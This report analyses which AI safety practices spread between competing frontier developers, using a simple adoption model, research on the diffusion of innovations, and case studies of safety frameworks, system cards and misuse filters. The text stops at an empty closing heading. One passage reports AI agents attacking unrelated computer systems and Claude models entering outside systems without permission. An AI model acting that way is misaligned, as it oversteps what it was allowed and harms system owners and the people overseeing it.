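# Which AI Safety Practices Spread Between Competing Developers and Which Do Not

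## Developers, safety practices and what it means for one to spread

A few companies train nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. They also mostly decide for themselves how to test a model for dangerous abilities, how to guard it against theft and misuse, and when to hold it back. Because they compete, each has reason to watch the others' safety practices and sometimes copy them. Some people in the industry hope this copying will raise standards faster than legislation could, while others expect competition to lower them.

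### The companies and what they compete for

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The leaders in late 2026 are three American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also train large models, but the finance writer Pejic (2026) judges in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that they lack clout in the market. The strongest Chinese challengers let anyone download their models. Quartz (2026) reported in July that one of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came close to its American rivals at lower cost.

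Which developer is winning the most customers depends on the measure. Pejic puts Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on building language models into their own software at 55%, close to double OpenAI's. The figure comes from *2026* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) describes an August survey in which Anthropic came third. Of 162 businesses that named a main platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, but its lead is shrinking.

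The companies need capital because training costs so much. By Pejic's count, Anthropic raised $107 billion in November 2026 through its stock market debut and a private placement. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies also hire each other's people. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of both OpenAI and xAI among that year's recruits.

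The value of government favor is harder to measure, but officials can open and close markets. In June 2026 the US government barred non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The vocabulary of safety practices

A *safety practice* is anything a developer does, or commits to doing, to lower the risk of harm from its models. Some practices are mainly documents. A *safety framework* sets out how a developer will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) explained when revising the policy that the original rested on if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated level of ability, for instance in biology that could help someone make a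 weapon, the company would bring in stricter safeguards. A *system card* is a narrower document that a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023.

Other practices are technical systems, such as the *misuse classifier*, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic runs these classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

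*Model weights* are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it. A thief who copied Claude's weights could use Claude without Anthropic's filters. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model* such as Kimi K3. For developers that keep their weights private, the research institute RAND has drawn up a scale of protection from *SL1*, which should stop amateurs, to *SL5*, which should stop the most capable states. In a passage that Anthropic quotes, RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible".

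The remaining terms concern restraint. *Restricted release* means giving a capable model only to selected users, or withholding it entirely. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A *conditional pause commitment* is a promise to stop training or release if safeguards fall short of a stated standard. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, promised to delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. A *competitor-contingent commitment* binds a developer only if its rivals do the same. Anthropic's promise moved toward this in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the promise no longer applies when Anthropic believes it is not in the lead.

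*Pacing* is the broadest of these terms and covers any deliberate slowing of the advance of AI capabilities, whether by a pause or by limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes the milder kind, in which training continues but companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

### Two races

A *race to the top* is competition in which each developer gains by matching or beating its rivals' safety practices. Anthropic has made this idea part of its reason for existing, and Amodei gave a full account of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). In his account, a careful company influences the others by publishing safety techniques they can use, producing risk analyses that help the public oversee the whole industry, and attracting talented people through its reputation, which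 puts pressure on rivals to match it.

Amodei describes the last of these in most detail. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because they knew it for some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few of these messages, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" take more interest in it. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him telling the same story at a 2024 conference: "before they know it, they have a team that's doing the same thing." Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate all this because it happens piecemeal.

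The evidence for the recruitment effect is the recollection of Amodei, who runs the company that the story makes look good. He names neither the practices nor the rivals. But outsiders can test whether practices spread this way. Recruits can cite only practices they have heard of, so well-known practices should spread much further than those kept internal.

Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which has the most influence on the others, but that a safety-minded company speeds up the whole field by taking the lead.

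In a *race to the bottom*, each developer gains by dropping safeguards that its rivals lack. If a company's misuse filter also blocks some harmless requests, for example, a rival without the filter serves those customers, and the company comes under pressure to loosen its own. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives." The critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, called an unregulated race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and offers the race to the top as a counterweight.

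Restraint does not always lose customers, however. Axios also reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon. But this was a burst of consumer interest in a very public refusal, which is weak evidence of how business customers would treat a safeguard they never hear about.

Both races can happen at once, over different practices. That possibility leads to a more specific, testable claim that practices spread between competitors when they are inexpensive, visible and well rewarded, and fail to spread when they are expensive, hidden or a threat to revenue. A published framework takes some staff time, anyone can read it, and recruits and lawmakers give credit for it. Strict security for model weights costs a great deal, and outsiders can barely see it. A pause is visible, but the company that pauses loses sales while its rivals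 continue. It would count against the claim if developers copied expensive practices from one another without a law or accident to push them, or if inexpensive and admired practices stayed with the company that invented them.

### Copying, and four other reasons for acting alike

In this report, a practice *spreads* when other developers adopt it at least partly because a rival did. Similar behavior alone does not show that a practice has spread, because it can have at least four other causes.

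Law is the plainest reason competitors might adopt the same practice without copying each other. California enacted its frontier AI law, S.B. 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so a company that first publishes one after those dates may be complying with the law rather than following its rivals. A practice can also spread first by copying and then by law. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest ones that mirrored what companies already did, while more demanding proposals failed. Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would imitate its framework and that the imitations would become voluntary standards or inform legislation. When legislation does follow, it extends one company's practice to companies that would never have copied it.

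Governments can also ask companies to adopt safety practices without legally requiring them to. Twenty companies signed safety commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they accepted: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Because the companies accepted the same measures on the same day at the president's request, none of them should be credited with leading the rest.

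A shared shock can also lead several developers to change their practices. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident. Companies that tighten their controls after such events may all be responding to the accidents rather than to each other.

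Safety practices can also spread when people change employers. An engineer who ran safety tests at OpenAI may set up the same tests at Anthropic because the engineer knows how. The company that gains the employee changes, even if the two companies aren't competing over safety. In Amodei's recruitment story, by contrast, the company that loses a candidate changes its behavior to win the next one.

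Three kinds of evidence help to separate these causes. Timing is the easiest to collect. Copying is more likely if a company acts within days of a rival and before any law or official request, and less likely if several companies act together just after an accident. Stated reasons help when they are specific, but companies have a motive to shade them because they would rather credit a president or their own judgment than a competitor. Adoption where no law requires the practice is the best evidence against legal compulsion. California's S.B. 53, for example, makes developers disclose only whether they used an outside auditor, so a developer that brings one in is going beyond what the state requires. Illinois has since approved a law that makes such audits compulsory, which will weaken this evidence over time.

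*Embedded evaluators* show how hard the sorting can be. These are outside researchers who work inside a developer, with access close to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12, the weekend Amodei's essay came out. No law had forced OpenAI to do so, and the White House Accord was still more than two weeks away. On timing alone, this is a very clear case of one developer copying another.

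But the accident had come first, and it had happened at OpenAI. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for writing the essay, so it may explain both pledges. The accord then added an official request. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16. In its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Anthropic's example probably made Altman's pledge come sooner and shaped its form, though the accident probably made some response likely anyway. It is hard to tell from outside how much the accord contributed to the November agreements.

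### From a document to a habit

Adoption also has three levels, and a practice may spread at one level but not the next. At the lowest, a developer publishes a document or makes a promise. At the second, it carries out the practice, which means hiring people, running tests and switching on filters. At the highest, it keeps to the practice even when that means losing a sale, missing a launch date or giving up its lead.

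A developer can commit to a practice in writing long before it puts the practice into effect. Anthropic wrote its framework in September 2023 and activated the stricter safeguards for dangerous models, including filters, in May 2025. The framework required those safeguards only once models became capable enough, so the delay is not a sign of bad faith. But a rival could have matched Anthropic's document in 2023 without yet having built any of the safeguards.

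By mid-October, Anthropic had opened its internal systems to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). OpenAI's embedded evaluator program also includes METR, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, under rules that limit what they may see.

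*Adoption in form only* means adopting a practice's name or document without its substance. The OpenAI pilot does not quite fit that description, because OpenAI has carried out part of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, and Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Adopting the practice doesn't show that either company will keep to it. An evaluator places little burden on a developer until the evaluator finds a reason to delay a launch. Promises to pause are similar. Anthropic's was in its policy for more than two years before the company made it conditional on its lead over competitors, and anyone counting documents during that time would have recorded the promise as adopted.

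## When copying a rival's safety practice pays

Whether a company gains by copying a rival's safety practice depends partly on how many other rivals already have it. A simple formula illustrates the trade-off. All the numbers below are invented, although developers have measured some of the real costs.

### Building the rule

In the simplest case, a developer has no rivals and no audience. It adopts a safety practice if h, the harm to itself that the practice prevents, is greater than c, what it loses in money, staff time and delay. The developer counts only harm that would have fallen on itself, such as a lawsuit or a failed launch, and ignores harm to others.

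Customers, recruits and officials may also reward a developer for having the practice, but only if they can detect it. If the reward is R and v is the chance that outsiders can tell whether the developer really has the practice, the developer should expect a reward of vR. It then adopts the practice if vR + h is greater than c.

Rivals change the sum in two ways. Once n of them have adopted the practice, a company without it looks careless, and p(n) is the penalty for lagging. Outsiders have to notice the lag before they can punish it, so v applies here too. Rivals without the practice may also take business from a company that has it, because they release models sooner or refuse fewer requests. That loss is d(n), and it shrinks as more rivals adopt. The developer therefore adopts when

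v(R + p(n)) + h > c + d(n)

The closest precedent for this rule is the threshold model in sociology. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks. The rule defines a company's threshold for adopting a safety practice in the same way.

### Three practices and five developers

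Suppose there are five identical developers, so that each has four rivals. Set R at 10 and p(n) at 2n, which means that every rival with the practice adds two points to the penalty for lagging. The other values differ by practice:

- A system card is easy to see and inexpensive (v = 0.9, h = 1, c = 3, d = 0).
- Strict security for model weights is hard to see and expensive (v = 0.1, h = 5, c = 40, d = 0).
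- A pause is easy to see and prevents more harm to the developer, but rivals who keep going take its customers (v = 0.9, h = 20, c = 10, d = 60 − 15n).

| Practice | Rivals with it (n) | Gain: v(R + p(n)) + h | Cost: c + d(n) | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 0 | 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Strict security | 0 | 0.1 × 10 + 5 = 6 | 40 | No |
| Strict security | 4 | 0.1 × 18 + 5 = 6.8 | 40 | No |
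| Strict security, if v were 0.9 | 4 | 0.9 × 18 + 5 = 21.2 | 40 | No |
| Pause | 0 | 0.9 × 10 + 20 = 29 | 10 + 60 = 70 | No |
| Pause | 1 | 0.9 × 12 + 20 = 30.8 | 10 + 45 = 55 | No |
| Pause | 2 | 0.9 × 14 + 20 = 32.6 | 10 + 30 = 40 | No |
| Pause | 3 | 0.9 × 16 + 20 = 34.4 | 10 + 15 = 25 | Yes |
| Pause | 4 | 0.9 × 18 + 20 = 36.2 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Yes |

The system card is worth publishing even if nobody else publishes one, so all five developers adopt it at once. Copying plays little part in this, except that somebody had to think of the idea. A rival's example matters more when a practice costs slightly too much to start alone. If the card cost 11 instead of 3, no company would publish first, because the benefit would be only 10. Once one rival had published, the benefit to each of the others would rise to 11.8, and they would follow. A single company that published first for unusual reasons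 could therefore lead the whole industry to do so.

The gain from strict security never covers its cost. Making the security easy to see roughly triples the gain when all four rivals have it, from 6.8 to 21.2, but that is still only about half the cost. R would also have to rise from 10 to about 31 for the gain to match the cost. Visibility multiplies the reward that customers and officials offer for good security, so if they offer little, visibility alone may not be enough.

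The pause has two stable outcomes. Either no company pauses, because none gains by going first, or all of them do, because none gains by leaving. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes the possibility of several stable outcomes as the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding about such situations. Each company would be 19 points better off if all five paused than if none did (0.9 × 10 + 20 − 10, with no penalty because nobody lags), yet none would go first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that companies can respond reasonably to their own circumstances and still produce a less safe result together, although liability and coordination can change this.

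A full pause is also fragile. On these figures, it survives if one company leaves, because each of the remaining four still sees three others pausing. If two leave together, each of the remaining three sees only two others pausing and would do better to leave as well. A company can respond only to pauses it believes are happening, so n is really the number of rivals it can confirm have stopped. Formal models of a race between developers treat this problem of mutual restraint in more detail.

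### What outsiders can tell

Research on how new ideas spread gives some support for the role of v. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, defined observability as how easily other people can see an innovation's results, and concluded that observable innovations spread faster. But he noted that the evidence was weaker than for some other traits, such as relative advantage, which is how much better an innovation seems than what it replaces. This fits the security example, in which a higher v couldn't make an unfavorable trade-off worthwhile.

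Rogers also described a "diffusion effect", the idea behind p(n), in which pressure from peers grows as more of them adopt. He was less sure that rewards stay constant, since a fashion can lose its social value once many people wear it. If safety practices work the same way, the first company to publish a system card earns more credit than the fifth, and R should fall as n rises. The rule keeps R fixed, so it may overstate how much each new adopter encourages the next.

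Visible things can spread whether or not they are worth having. *Diffusion of Innovations* gives the example of the Harvestore, a navy-blue steel and glass silo that cost $30,000 to $70,000. Most agricultural experts recommended something cheaper, but the Harvestore dominated a farm's skyline and prominently displayed its maker's name, and some farmers bought two. CAT scanners spread similarly among hospitals. The number in the United States rose from 6 in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980, and congressional researchers concluded that this happened without detailed proof that the scanners were safe and effective. A high v and a high R therefore help predict that a safety practice will spread, but they aren't evidence that it works.

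It is hard for outsiders to see how well a developer secures its model weights. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced economists to the idea of a credence quality, which buyers can't judge even after using the product. In car repair, a standard example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a business can use Claude every day without learning anything about how well Anthropic guards the weights.

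Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, worked out when competition keeps the sellers of such services honest. One condition is that either the customer can verify what the seller did or the seller is liable for an inadequate result. A driver who asks the mechanic to leave the old part in the trunk is using verification. In the adoption rule, verification raises v and liability raises h. AI security is a harder case than car repair because a developer's customers may never hear that somebody stole the weights, whereas a driver finds out if the car still won't start.

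Even a visible safety practice may reveal little about the company that adopts it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows why, using education as an example. Strong workers produce 2 and weak workers produce 1, but an employer can't tell them apart before hiring. A unit of education costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A strong worker who studies nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 paid without studying. A weak worker would net only 0.5, so doesn't study. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If studying cost weak workers as little as strong ones, everyone would do it and the employer would learn nothing.

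A system card is a weak signal of safety if a careless developer can write one as easily as a careful one. Letting outside evaluators publish their findings is probably a better signal, because a careless developer has more to lose from it. Spence's signaling model describes job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, but AI developers sell to the same customers repeatedly. If those customers eventually discover that a system card was misleading, the developer can lose their business, so even a card that is easy to write is somewhat informative.

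### The document without the practice

Companies have another reason to publish documents that reveal little. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt the rules and departments society expects of them, whether or not these improve the work. An organization without them looks negligent and may face higher insurance premiums and legal liability. Their examples include No Smoking signs, which protect a building's owner from charges of negligence "regardless of their enforcement". The organization then keeps its formal rules separate from its daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. As a result, companies in the same industry can have similar formal rules but behave quite differently.

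The rule shows how developers could adopt security in form only. Suppose a developer can publish a security policy without building the security. The policy costs 3 points, prevents no harm by itself, and is as easy to see as a system card. Publishing it first brings in 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so all five developers publish one. Building the security would cost another 40 points and bring in about 6 more, so none of them builds it.

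Meyer and Rowan also predicted that organizations of this kind would try to minimize inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI did the opposite when they let in embedded evaluators, although OpenAI's limits on what its evaluators may see are closer to the prediction. Meyer and Rowan didn't regard decoupling as simple fraud, because they thought people who display confidence in their organization's rules often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. An empty security policy might therefore lead to some real security later if the engineers take it seriously.

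### Why the developer's share of the harm is small

In the pause example, h was 20 and the possible loss of business was 60. There are reasons to expect such an imbalance. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that unsafe products also hurt people who never bought them. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Harm to outsiders counts toward h only if the law makes the company pay for it, and no company can pay more than it has. So h probably covers the smallest share of the total harm when that harm is catastrophic.

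Delay reduces h further. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) reports that innovations that guard against a future harm spread slowly, partly because the reward comes late. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples of precautions people are slow to take. Strict security is similar in that the developer sees nothing happen when it works.

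The size of d(n) is more open to dispute. Askell and colleagues described how the first company to market can lock in customers and secure scarce researchers and hardware, which would make any delay expensive. But they conceded that latecomers often do better, partly because they can use what the leader has learned, and they presented their analysis as a pessimistic case. On the figures above, a pause loses a developer 60 points of business, but the developer would pause alone if the loss were less than 19.

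There is some experimental evidence that people respond to their rivals' choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied the race. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically weaker.

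These findings were exploratory, and the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk of a setback was 60% or 90%, which is a reason to doubt that decision-makers weigh h as carefully as the rule assumes. But the players were individuals in a short game, without the safety teams or lawyers that a company would consult.

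### Convictions, staff and lawsuits

Companies may not decide purely on profit, an objection that also came up in farm research decades ago. The economist Zvi Griliches found that profitability explained about 30% of the variation in how fast American farmers adopted hybrid corn, and he expected economic factors to dominate in the long run. *Diffusion of Innovations* counters that farmers "are not 100 percent economic men". The same is true of the people who run AI companies, several of whom say they entered the field because they feared what AI might do.

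A founder's conviction raises h, because a founder who cares about strangers counts harm to them as a loss. To pause alone, a developer would need h to exceed 61 instead of 20. The next company to pause would need more than 44 and the one after that more than 27, after which the remaining two would join for ordinary commercial reasons. On these figures, one determined founder can't bring about a general pause, but three might, even if they aren't all equally determined. This is why threshold models use the whole range of people's thresholds instead of the average.

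Pressure from staff belongs in R and p(n), since employees can reward a careful company by joining it and punish a laggard by leaving. A single v is too crude here, because a company's security engineers know exactly how it protects its weights, while outsiders can barely see it. Even with v at 1, strict security wouldn't be worthwhile for the first developer to adopt unless R rose above 35. Employees could raise R that far only if they cared a great deal about security and were hard to replace.

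Fear of liability mainly affects h, because a court can make a developer pay for harm to other people. It may also raise p(n), if courts judge negligence by what competitors do. v could be much higher in a lawsuit than in the market, since lawyers can demand internal records that customers never see. Askell and colleagues thought regulation, liability and market pressure were the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too gain from being early. So a law could make strict security worthwhile for a developer even if customers notice no difference.

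These additions make the rule more realistic but also easier to abuse. If a company adopts an expensive practice, an analyst can always say that its founder's convictions must have made h large, and if it refuses, that d(n) must have been larger. A rule that can explain every outcome predicts nothing. *Diffusion of Innovations* finds a similar fault in most earlier research on why innovations spread, which measured an innovation's traits only after people had adopted it.

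To avoid this, a researcher would have to estimate the terms before companies decide, using evidence other than the decisions themselves. Costs could come from budgets, and v from asking outsiders to guess which companies have a practice and checking their answers. The researcher should also use the same values for every practice. To build strict security out of conviction when no rival did, a founder would have to value the harm avoided at 39, nearly eight times the commercial figure of 5. Pausing alone would require only about three times the commercial figure. If that founder's company built the security but wouldn't pause until its rivals did, either conviction was not the reason for the security or the other numbers were wrong.

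## Practices that spread: published frameworks, model reports and misuse filters

Since 2023, safety frameworks, system cards and filters against biological misuse have each spread from one or two developers to several of the leading ones. Frameworks and system cards are documents, so their adoption fits the prediction that inexpensive, visible practices spread. But governments also asked for these documents, so copying explains only part of their adoption. Filters cost more and are a harder test of the prediction.

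### Safety frameworks

The idea for these frameworks came from outside the companies. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls developing and pitching it with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. Anthropic published the first framework on September 19, 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what a good one should contain: the abilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed, the tests, the response if protections fell short, and a way to hold the company to its commitments. METR supplied sample wording for each part and hoped that more than one developer would have a framework within a few months.

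OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI's is the better evidence of copying, because no law or formal pledge required it. But OpenAI could also have gotten the idea from METR's template, which was available to everyone, or from a British minister and a California state senator who had already discussed it in public. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit, where Google promised to have one.

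The Seoul pledge accounts for most of the later adopters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025, nine of which published theirs after the Seoul summit. Meta published its framework on February 3, 2025, about 17 months after Anthropic and a week before the Paris summit, the pledge's deadline. xAI released a draft the same month.

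All twelve companies that published frameworks had signed the pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did neither. A company willing to publish is also more willing to sign, so the pledge may not have caused all nine late adoptions. But if rivalry had been enough to make companies publish, some company outside the pledge should have published too. Signing did not guarantee publication either, since METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories without a framework, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

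By 2026 the law had become the main influence on these frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, while Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had none. Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 and kept revising its original policy, of which METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. OpenAI had other reasons to revise its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began the rewrite in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks.

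### System cards

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 included a test by METR (then called ARC Evals) of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Anthropic published a report on dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3 Opus in May 2024, and Meta covered biological risk in its July 2024 paper on Llama 3. The practice was routine by February 2025, when Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's card for its deep research tool came out a day apart. Both cards examined how much the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

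It is hard to say how much of this was copying. In July 2023, four months after the GPT-4 card, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta promised the White House they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Anthropic and Meta were therefore keeping a promise as well as following OpenAI. xAI, which did not sign that promise, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, although it had committed in its draft framework to sharing test results.

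California's S.B. 53 now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of their risk assessments, so a system card published in late 2026 is weak evidence that one developer copied another. The quality of the testing still varies. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ in mid-2026 and four of the other six companies an F.

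In February 2026 Anthropic committed to publishing "Risk Reports" every three to six months, explaining how its models' abilities, the ways people might misuse them and the company's safeguards fit together. S.B. 53 ties its reports to model releases instead, so if rivals start publishing regular reports like Anthropic's, they will more likely be copying Anthropic than responding to the law.

### Filters against biological misuse

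A misuse classifier takes much more work than a document, even apart from the cost of running it. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude and keep updating both together. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partners selling Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters.

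Anthropic published its research on these classifiers in early 2025 and switched them on for its most capable model that May. OpenAI had put a monitor for biological and chemical requests on its o3 model in April, and it added stronger safeguards to ChatGPT's agent in July. It isn't clear from these dates which company led and which followed. Anthropic says "some companies" have adopted classifiers similar to its own, but it does not name them.

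A better explanation is that both companies had earlier made similar promises. Anthropic had promised stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI had set a similar threshold for models that could help a "novice", and required safeguards before release. Their models approached these thresholds within months of each other. If OpenAI copied Anthropic, it did so mainly in 2023, when adopting a framework required little of a company, and the promise became demanding only later. This is some evidence that such documents can affect practice.

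Karnofsky goes further, arguing that Anthropic would not have made its filters so hard to evade if it had not had its framework. He helped design the framework, so he has an interest in saying this. But he also doubts whether the filters were worth all the effort, which makes the rest of his account more believable.

S.B. 53 explains less here, because it requires developers to describe their safeguards but doesn't prescribe a particular filter. It is unclear how far classifiers have spread beyond the leading developers. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks of Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere mention measures such as monitoring a model's answers, but don't specify which measures apply at which level of danger. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described outside checks on their misuse safeguards, and both made the checks optional. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute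 counted Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's constructive efforts on the most extreme risks, but its reviewers called those efforts "entirely inadequate".

### Anthropic's verdict on its own influence

When revising its policy in February 2026, Anthropic reviewed the original and credited it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. It also said that the principles behind such voluntary standards had helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. The dates support the first claim better for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind. Anthropic did not mention METR's role or the Seoul pledge in its review.

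Anthropic also described a failure. It had planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a capability threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act too, but the evidence was ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic concluded that evidence this uncertain was a weak basis for asking the rest of the industry to act.

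Anthropic's review of its own influence deserves some suspicion, and so does its admission of failure, which it was using to justify weaker promises. But the failure is plausible, because rivals can copy a published framework without agreeing that a particular model is dangerous, whereas acting on Anthropic's alarm required that agreement.

### Which White House promises companies kept

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the practices of 16 companies that had made the same eight promises. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion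 with their co-authors.

The average company scored 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The table gives the average score for each promise. The right-hand column, calculated from the study's scores, covers only the frontier developers in the sample: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Promise | All 16 companies | Four frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark or label AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% |
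| Report publicly on models | 64% | 82% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Share safety information | 53% | 88% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 83% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Secure model weights | 23% | 42% |

Security for model weights comes last in both columns, as expected from the claim about expensive, hidden practices. (The study also gives its overall average as 17%, because Palantir scores zero in the text but full marks in the table.) But the scores measure what companies disclosed, so they can't show whether a developer neglected security or had excellent security and kept it secret.

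Wang and colleagues also gave full marks for watermarking to companies that make no audio or images, but made no similar allowance on security for companies that mostly don't develop models. This exaggerates the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Among the eight companies that do make audio or images, the average score for watermarking was 84%, still higher than for any other promise.

The public-reporting scores are more revealing because the promise itself was to disclose information. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. Companies evidently found it easier to report capabilities because doing so also helps sell the models.

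Rewards for outsiders who find flaws are a problem for the claim. They cost little compared with training a model, and they work only if people know about them, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on them. The frontier developers scored much higher on these rewards and on red-teaming, so both practices may have spread among close competitors without reaching the wider industry. But they also faced the most public scrutiny, which could also explain their higher scores.

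### The same headings, with little beneath them

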